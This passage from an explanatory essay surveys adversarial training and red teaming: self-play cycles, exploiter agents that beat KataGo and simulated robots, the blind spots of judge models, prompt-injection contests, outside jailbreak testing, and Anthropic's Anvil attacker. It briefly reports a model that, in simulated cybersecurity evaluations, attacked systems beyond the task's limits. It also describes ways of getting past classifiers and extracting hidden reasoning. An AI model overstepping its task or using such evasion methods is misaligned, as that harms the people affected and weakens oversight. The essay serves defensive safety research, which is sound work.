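| Attacker 4 (uses A) | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

If both sides were improving steadily, the rates would rise down each column, as the attackers got better, and fall along each row, as the defenders did. Instead, attacker 4 is no better than attacker 1, and an attack that defender 1 blocks works again on defender 3.

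A developer who followed only the current pair would miss this. The attack success rate for current pairs alternates between 10% and 50%, falling every time the defender learns, so measuring it only after the defender's updates would give a reassuring 10% each time. Saving too few checkpoints can also hide the cycle, because every fourth checkpoint in this example would be the same team. A slow cycle can look like steady progress if the run ends too early. In the spiralling game, where each lap takes 32 steps, attack success falls for about eight steps before it rises again.

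The next table gives the real results for Wang and colleagues' Gemma models on web tasks kept out of training. "Imitation" means the models after they had learned from examples but before reinforcement learning.

| Attacker | Untrained defender | Imitation | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Imitation | 16% | 22% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
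| Round 5 | 29% | 30% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Round 10 | 44% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| Round 15 | 55% | 53% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

Later attackers succeed more often against every defender in the table. Once reinforcement learning starts, no attacker succeeds more often against a later defender than against the one before it. Both models were therefore improving, and attack success between current pairs rose from 2% to 37% because the attacker improved faster.

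We can also separate the transitive and cyclic parts by treating the attacker and defender from each stage as a team. A team's rating is its average score against all five teams, with its score against itself set to zero. The ratings are −25, −16, −2, +16 and +27 points, and every later team beats every earlier one. Differences in rating account for more than 99% of the variation in the scores between teams, so there is almost no cyclic part.

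The ratings for Qwen3 14B also rose at every stage, but only because the attacker improved. The five attackers' average success rate against the defender was 7.2% before training and 7.4% at the end. The final attacker succeeded 17% of the time against the final defender and 12% against the untrained one. Training only against the latest defender may have made the attacker especially good at beating it, although with three runs the difference could be chance. A team's rating can therefore rise without its defender becoming safer.

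These tables can't show whether past attackers prevented a cycle, because both come from runs that used past attackers. A cycle shorter than the five-round gap between checkpoints could also go unnoticed. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems beaten may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen. GPT-Red's later attacker checkpoints did better against nearly all the defenders, which is also encouraging, but that result covers only one kind of task.

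Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both designed their methods to avoid cycles, but neither team shows a language model cycling. A direct test would run the same training several times with past opponents and several times without, saving both models after every round. If the runs without past opponents were cycling, old attackers would regain success against later defenders, and the gain would exceed the variation between repeated runs. A 15-round run produces 16 attackers and 16 defenders, counting the starting models, so testing every attacker against every defender takes 256 pairings and no further training.

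## What exploiter agents revealed in StarCraft and Go

Comparing checkpoints can reveal a weakness only if one of the saved attackers exploits it. To look for other weaknesses, researchers can freeze a finished agent and train a new opponent, called an exploiter, solely to beat it. Exploiters have beaten agents that had trained against themselves for a long time, including a Go program far stronger than any human.

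### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that control simulated robots in two-player contests. In one, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The agents had trained in pairs for at least 680 million time steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. The team froze the runner and trained a new blocker from scratch for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but not its weights.

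The new blocker never learned to stand up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of games, while the ordinary blocker won 47%.

Blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar sight alone doesn't explain the runner's losses to the exploiter. The team then hid the blocker's real position, so that the runner always saw it in a typical starting pose. With this change, the runner beat the exploiter 99% of the time, which shows that the exploiter had won by affecting what the runner saw. But hiding the position also made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%.

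The method didn't always work. In sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses, the exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One agent fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling exploiter. Against two other agents, the exploiter did worse than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against the exploiter, which cut the exploiter's win rate to about 10%. They then trained new exploiters against the improved runner, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new exploiters still lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, which the further training had not prevented.

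The original agents had already trained against past opponents, which is one remedy for cycling. This helps an agent keep beating opponents it has already faced, but none of those opponents had used lying down as a strategy.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind made exploiters part of training for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. In StarCraft, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Many strategies beat one another in cycles, and plain self-play can go around these cycles indefinitely.

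New strategies are also hard to discover. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Training then discourages building them before the agent has learned their value.

AlphaStar's agents began by imitating human players, using 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind then trained a league of 12 agents that all started from imitation networks but had separate weights. The league had three kinds of agent, and DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of each as future opponents.

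| Agent | Opponents | When the league saved a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents and all past players | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions if it rarely won | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After every saved copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After a quarter of saved copies |

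Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter could use a strategy that lost to most other players, as long as it beat its targets. Resetting an exploiter encouraged it to find a different strategy next time.

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were none, they played current main agents instead.

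To choose among past players, the league used a method called prioritised fictitious self-play. If an agent beats a past player with probability p, its chance of facing that player again is proportional to

(1 − p)ᵏ

where k sets how strongly the method favours difficult opponents. Main exploiters, and main agents that were struggling, used p(1 − p) instead, which favours opponents of about the same strength. The table shows an invented example with three past players and k = 2.

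| Agent's win rate against the player | Chance if all are equally likely | Chance when favouring difficult opponents | Chance when favouring close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 24% | 65% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 23% |

By the end, the league contained almost 900 players. If an agent were equally likely to face each of them, it could lose to one unusual strategy every time and barely lower its average win rate. Favouring difficult opponents makes the agent face that strategy often enough to learn to counter it.

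### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in a smaller setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. They measured the main agents' strength with an Elo rating, which rises as a player beats stronger opponents. They also scored each league by how well its best mixture of agents did against a rival league's best mixture. A higher score means the league is harder to exploit.

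| League | Main agents' Elo | League score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The Elo comparison may favour leagues with exploiters, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from an earlier full run. Exploiters also need their own computing power, and Vinyals and colleagues don't show how much the main agents would have gained from using it instead.

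In a separate comparison without exploiters, plain self-play reached an Elo of 1519, almost as high as the 1540 for a mixture of self-play and difficult past opponents. The team also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. Averaged over training, this was 46% for self-play and about 70% for the mixture. The self-play agent could no longer reliably beat some of its old versions, even though its Elo was only 21 points lower.

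Vinyals and colleagues then counted three-player cycles, in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. This difference is too large to be explained by exploiters making up most of the league. The exploiters supplied many specialised strategies, while the main agents improved fairly steadily.

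The matches against humans don't show how easily someone could have exploited AlphaStar. It played under anonymous accounts, so people couldn't study it over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained new opponents against finished agents in six simple two-player video games. It tested two new methods, only one of which trains with an exploiter. Both produced agents that were harder to exploit than agents trained with PSRO or a form of fictitious play. An exploiter may therefore be useful, but it may not be the only way to make an agent robust.

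### How an exploiter beat KataGo

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The program then searches ahead, and the length of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained exploiters against frozen copies of KataGo. The training worked as follows:

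1. The exploiter started with random weights. The team assumed that an attacker couldn't copy KataGo's weights, and they also expected a random start to encourage new ways of playing.
2. Before each move, the exploiter searched ahead. It used its own network to consider its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't read the weights or use them to calculate better attacks.
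3. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. It began against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions, and later to longer searches, as it improved.

The first exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The exploiter left stray stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass without capturing them. Human players would usually agree to remove such stones, but under the computer rules KataGo lost the points for that territory. KataGo had trained with these rules, among others, so this was a real mistake. The team then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 test games.

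The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program. Training the second exploiter took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows how often it won, including when the passing patch was turned off.

| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
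| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move.

The exploiter got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The term in the papers is "cyclic attack", but "ring attack" avoids confusion with cycles in training. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

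The exploiter beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, yet even amateurs could beat the exploiter because it played badly apart from this trick and a person can easily see that the ring is in danger. An attacker needs only one such cycle, even if cycles become rare near the top of a game, as Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture implies.

### How far the weakness extended

Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. They are still low, partly because its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

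One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from the exploiter's games. Without computer help, he beat a highly ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would almost always be enough for a professional to win. Other people used the attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Separately trained programs therefore had much the same weakness, as unrelated language models sometimes do.

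### The defences and the new exploiters

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original exploiter with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for the equivalent of another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move.

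In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, an exploiter and KataGo took turns training for nine rounds. The third used a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly, instead of KataGo's type of network, which builds up patterns from small areas of the board. The 27% rate in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary.

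| Defence | Exploiter | Visits | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
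| Nine rounds of training | Exploiter from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained exploiter | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained exploiter | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The exploiter needed 6% as much computing power as the network it beat. It was less effective when KataGo searched for longer.

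The nine-round defence most closely resembles the attack-and-patch loop for language models. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. The exploiter then trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier exploiters, while the exploiters generally beat earlier versions of KataGo.

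Tseng and colleagues trained a new exploiter that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train that KataGo. Yet comparing the checkpoints would have suggested steady progress with no cycle. So both sides can improve steadily against each other while the defender keeps a serious weakness. The encouraging checkpoint results for GPT-Red and the Gemma web agents don't rule this out.

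The nine rounds also showed how a weak attacker can make a defender look strong. Three of the exploiters did relatively badly against the versions they had trained to beat, but the final exploiter beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues think the three exploiters got stuck in training and that KataGo was no safer in those rounds.

The defence did make attacks harder, and the newly trained exploiter won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits. KataGo quickly learned to resist each fixed attack, but finding new attacks took much longer, and the exploiters used 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less computing power.

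The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games even to the original exploiter, which had never trained against it, so the ring weakness did not depend on KataGo's usual kind of network.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later combined the two kinds of network. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the probability that the ring attack would work fell from 70.4% with an ordinary network to 23.9% with the combined one. But Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new exploiter against the combined network, which was the test the earlier defences had failed.

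KataGo switched to transformer networks for self-play in August 2026. Its training site calculates ratings from games between different KataGo networks, so the ratings wouldn't show whether a new exploiter could beat those networks.

### Why self-play missed the ring

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because KataGo's only opponent was a copy of itself. If its network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, KataGo will defend the ring badly, and the copy playing the other side is unlikely to attack it. Self-play therefore rarely produces the games that would correct the mistake.

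KataGo's developer gives a simpler explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings are so rare in self-play that the network has too little data to learn to handle them. They also vary in size, shape and how close they are to capture, so learning to handle one doesn't teach the network to handle the others. Each exploiter finds one or two versions that work and has little incentive to find more. *Go has been un-solved* includes an estimate that rings appeared in much less than a few tenths of a percent of games before the developer added them. Raising their share to a few tenths of a percent was enough to change many of KataGo's predictions within two months.

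Ju and colleagues tested the ring attack on networks that had learned from a million human games, without self-play, and the ordinary network was still highly vulnerable. This supports the simpler explanation, because it shows that self-play isn't necessary to create the weakness. But more than a decade's worth of processor time spent on self-play never supplied enough of the missing examples to fix it.

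Self-play can reduce exploitability in other games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive checkpoints of Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. The later checkpoints were harder to exploit. But the exploiters used a fairly simple learning method, so they may have missed weaknesses that a better method would find.

The Go results also can't show whether an attacker should be unrelated to its target. The exploiters started from different weights than KataGo, but they also faced a frozen opponent and didn't need to play well against anyone else. Nobody in these studies started an exploiter from KataGo's own weights to see whether it would also find the ring attack. AlphaStar's exploiters started from the same kind of imitation network as the main agents and still found useful strategies. The evidence therefore favours training an attacker's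 weights separately and giving it a narrow goal, but those weights could start as a copy of the defender's.

### How language models differ

KataGo's failure is weaker evidence against Self-RedTeam than it may seem. In Go, both players have the same moves and the same goal. A network in self-play has to play well on both sides, and it usually loses if it plays strange moves that work only against one weakness. In red teaming, the attacker's job is to make the defender fail. Self-RedTeam gives its attacker separate instructions and rewards, so the attacker can specialise even though it shares the defender's weights.

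Language models may also find new attacks more easily. A jailbreak can succeed in a single message, while a ring attack takes many moves and the exploiter learns whether it won only at the end of the game. Language models also start from a great deal of human writing, including descriptions of how people deceive each other. Human data helped AlphaStar, whose Elo in the smaller setting fell from 1540 to 149 without it. But attacks over a long conversation or agent task are more like Go, because early steps may bring no reward.

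In Go, the rules decide who won, so the reward is exact, whereas the judge that scores a language model can be wrong. KataGo still had a weakness after self-play with exact rewards, so even a perfect judge would not guarantee that self-play finds every weakness.

A language model can also refuse a harmful request safely, whereas a Go player who passes too early can lose the game, as KataGo's first exploiter showed. But refusing harmless requests makes a model less useful, and refusal protects the model only if it detects the danger. KataGo often failed to do so, estimating that it was almost certain to win until just before it lost its ring of stones.

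Hiding the opponent from the simulated runner had a similar drawback. A web agent that ignored everything it read would resist indirect prompt injections, but it couldn't do its job.

In other ways, language models are harder to defend than Go programs. A Go player chooses from a few hundred moves at most, while an attacker can write almost anything. A perfect Go strategy is also as robust as possible, so Go need not involve a trade-off like the one between safety and over-refusal. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected these features to make defence easier. A low success rate is also more useful against a language model, because someone with a jailbreak that rarely works can keep trying, whereas an exploiter that wins 4% of its Go games has mostly failed.

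Like GPT-Red, the Go exploiters had better access to their target than most outsiders would have. They could read KataGo's predictions for any position and play a frozen copy as often as they liked. A company could test its own chatbot this way before release by giving an exploiter the same access.

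## How well the gains hold against outside attackers

The judge that scores a language model can make mistakes, unlike the rules of Go. It is often a language model too, sometimes from the same family as the attacker and the defender, in which case all three may share a blind spot. The defender gets no practice on attacks the attacker never writes, and when the judge mistakes a harmful reply for a safe one, training rewards the defender for that reply.

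### How a measured rate can reach zero

Suppose there are four kinds of attack, A, B, C and D, and each initially works half the time. The attacker uses only A and B, equally often. The judge detects the defender's failures on A and C but not on B and D. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of attack | In-house attacker uses it | Judge recognises the failure | Failure rate before training | Failure rate after training |
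|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| B | Yes | No | 50% | 50% |
| C | No | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| D | No | No | 50% | 50% |

The judge counts 25% of the attacks as successes before training, all of them from A, and none after. But an outsider who splits attempts evenly among all four kinds succeeds 50% of the time before training and 37.5% after. Failures on B could become more common, because the judge rewards them as safe replies.

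Rescoring the attacks with a different judge would expose the failures on B, unless the attacker had already dropped B because it earned no reward. Exposing the failures on C would require a different attacker, and exposing those on D would require both a different attacker and a different judge.

### Do judges miss their own family's failures?

Training can exploit a judge's mistakes. In AdvGame, the attacker, defender and judge were all Qwen models, and one version earned higher rewards during training but did worse on outside tests judged by GPT-4o. But a judge from another family might have been just as easy to exploit. In Self-RedTeam, a Qwen defender trained with a Qwen judge was slightly safer than one trained with WildGuard as the judge, even when WildGuard scored them.

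One model family can easily end up in several roles in the same experiment. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) took a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed and had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol make it safe again. Sol wrote the training examples, and GPT-6 Luna graded the replies, three times per question. On questions kept out of training, Luna graded the unrepaired model's replies as harmful 470 times out of 663, the repaired model's once, and those of Google's official release 26 times. On harmless requests, it graded the repaired model's replies as refusals 25 times out of 348, compared with 8 for the official release.

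The single harmful grade reflects only the harm that a GPT model detected in a model taught by another GPT model. A simple check would be to have another company's model grade the same replies. Skye and Eam themselves want tests that truly differ from the training.

Using several judges helps, but only with the replies they review. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), three judge models re-examined every apparent success, but no other replies, and decided by majority vote. This removes false alarms but can't catch harmful replies that the original scoring had passed as safe.

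To measure family bias directly, researchers could have people label the harmful replies from several model families, then count how many each judge misses. If judges share their family's blind spots, each should miss more harmful replies from its own family than judges from other families do.

### What people found in the injection challenge

Human attackers are a good test of these blind spots because they don't belong to any model family. In the injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the planted instruction and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could see the conversation leading up to the attack, which a real attacker usually can't.

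The contestants' success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The attacks carried over between different developers' models, but mainly from robust models to weaker ones.

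| Model the attacks had beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% in every case |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% against more vulnerable models |

An attack that works once on a model may fail the next time. Successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least 50% of the time when replayed against the same model. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 therefore worked on other companies' models about as reliably as they could be expected to work on Opus itself. But there were only 44 of these attacks, and contestants could adapt a successful attack for use on another model, which may make transfer look easier than it is.

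Among attacks that had already beaten another model, only those that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time against Opus. This could be because Sonnet and Opus are related, but Sonnet was also much harder to break than most of the models. Attacks that beat Claude Haiku 4.5, another relative, did not reach that rate. The robustness of the model an attack has already beaten seems to predict the attack's success against Opus better than that model's family does.

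Attacks collected from weaker models are therefore a poor test of a robust model, as are fixed attacks in general. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which found that attacks adapted to a defence could easily get past defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found a similar contrast in newer models. Across 7,826 harmful requests, fixed methods of disguising the request almost always failed, and most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's replies.

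### Outside tests of OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI measured GPT-5.6's low failure rates against GPT-Red in its own tests, and TechRepublic noted in August 2026 that the model still needed independent testing. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted practically all known injections that arrive through connected apps, but only 91.0% of a stronger set aimed at search and other tools.

Outsiders had more success with jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 before release. According to the security vendor Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, some within hours. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests with little change. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

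OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 processor. The outside testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI may have found some of the same ones, so this doesn't prove that the testers found kinds of attack that the automated search had missed.

The predecessor, GPT-5.5, had done no better. Digital Today reports that testers took about six hours to get around its safeguards, and then got dangerous replies to every malicious prompt they had prepared. These results agree with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. They don't contradict OpenAI's results on prompt injections, since GPT-Red had trained mainly on those. A direct test of the injection results would let people adapt their injections to GPT-5.6, as GPT-Red could.

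OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol, a model from the next generation, showed 99.99% resistance to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Outsiders still find injections that work on the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested. These include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark that has recorded a successful attack on that model. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in finding such failures, but its results are still valid if its method for checking whether an attack succeeded is sound.

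Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures jailbreaks with private test questions, so developers can't train on them. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra's low rate is encouraging, but the comparison can't show how much training against an in-house attacker contributed to it.

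Outside attackers can also be more effective against some model families than others. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trained against Claude models, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution in comparing different models' results against it. Shade may find Claude's weaknesses more easily than those of other models, which would make Claude look less robust than it is by comparison.

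Some failures occur without an attacker. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in pre-release simulated cybersecurity evaluations, Astra attacked systems outside the limits of the task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The testers had turned off the classifiers meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

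Yet Astra resisted GPT-Red's indirect injections better than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Training against an injection attacker teaches a model to ignore other people's instructions, but not to avoid overstepping while pursuing the task it was given.

### Anvil, Claude's search for failures in Claude

Anthropic's Anvil comes closer than most systems to a model acting as its own adversary. It runs many Claude agents in parallel, each trying to get past the safeguards on Claude models and revising its approach after every reply. The main targets are classifiers, separate models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Anvil relies mostly on Claude's existing abilities, so it is an example of a model attacking related models, but not of co-training.

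Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares Anvil with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anvil and the human participants tried to get answers to the same eight questions about biological weapons, past three generations of classifiers. Anvil beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

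智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's announcement, describes one test in which Anvil and human experts tried to get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. Anvil had its first substantial success after 435 requests, and the experts had theirs after about 102,200. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious.

Some of this speed probably comes from inside access. 智东西 reports that an older in-house system, which had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores, completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118 with a similar budget. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from. An outsider who sees only whether a request went through has a harder job.

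Anvil also needs an attacker without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic left the safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the attacker's sessions, mostly at the first request. Self-RedTeam had the same problem when its Llama attacker refused to write attacks.

None of this shows that Claude is especially good at attacking Claude. Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model, so the attacker's capability matters. To test whether being from the same model family also helps, Anthropic could run Anvil on a similarly capable model from another company, with the same tools.

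### What the human attackers added

Anthropic also had Claude sort samples of both sides' attempts in the biology tests into 54 attack strategies. Both sides used 30 of them, the humans alone used 18, and Anvil alone used 6. A developer who relied only on Anvil would have missed a third of the strategies. The strategies that only the humans used were weaker, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anvil also scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies.

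These counts allow a rough estimate of how many strategies both sides missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times. The humans used 48 strategies in all, and Anvil used 30 of those, or 62.5%. If Anvil's 36 strategies are also 62.5% of all that exist, the total is

36 / 0.625 = 57.6

so about four strategies escaped both sides. The method assumes that a strategy one side finds is no likelier than any other to turn up on the other side. In practice, both sides probably find the easy strategies and miss the hard ones, in which case the true number is higher. Claude's sorting is another possible source of error, since it may have merged attacks whose differences it didn't recognise.

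In the cybersecurity tests, outside experts found a risk that the scores leave out. They tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11, while Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations. Anthropic found that in nine of the 11 cases, the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards for part of the work. It didn't count those cases because its rules required the protected model to perform every step. That rule is reasonable for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker can use several models too.

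### Did the safeguards improve for real users?

Anthropic used Anvil to test and improve the classifiers that prevent leaks of hidden reasoning. It built a set of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using this set cut evaluation time for a new version from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order. Anvil needed roughly three times as many requests to get past the newer classifiers. For Opus 5.5, the number of requests at which half the sessions had succeeded rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

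The best evidence comes from real traffic, which includes attacks by people Anthropic had no part in choosing. 智东西 reports these results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Successful extraction attempts in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction attempts in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The gains therefore extended to outside attackers. But on Opus 5, real attempts still succeeded 8.1% of the time, even though the classifiers missed almost none of the fixed attacks. The 0% figure for Fable 5.1 covers only leaks that Anthropic could recognise in the traffic. Anthropic also made other improvements during this period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole decline.

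### Combining inside and outside attackers

A developer can use both. An in-house attacker can run continuously before release, when a flaw is easiest to fix, and repeat its tests on every new version. Human testing is slower. 智东西 reports that one group of bounty hunters spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight biology questions. GPT-Red was expensive to train, but OpenAI can reuse it on later models.

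Outsiders can supply strategies that the in-house attacker lacks, and the in-house attacker can then develop them. The clearest evidence is the 18 strategies that only humans used. Anvil did better than the humans on most of the strategies they shared, so it might also outdo them on the strategies it missed if Anthropic gave it those as starting points. Outsiders can also start without the habits an in-house attacker picks up in training. In Go, a newly trained exploiter beat a version of KataGo that had become robust to the adversaries it regularly trained against.

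In one collaboration, UK AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. The institute had found universal jailbreaks both manually and with automated attacks, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to improve and measure its monitoring. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before release.

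Both companies plan to keep using outsiders. OpenAI intends to scale up GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) still lists bug bounties and intelligence about real attackers among the company's methods, even after Anvil outperformed the bounty hunters. The roadmap also says Anthropic "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

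Once a developer trains on an outsider's attacks, those attacks are no longer an independent test, so someone has to hold some back. In the injection challenge, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models, but gave the full set only to the British and American institutes. The institutes could therefore test a company's next model on attacks that had succeeded against its rivals' models. For a new GPT model, the 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 would probably be the hardest to resist.
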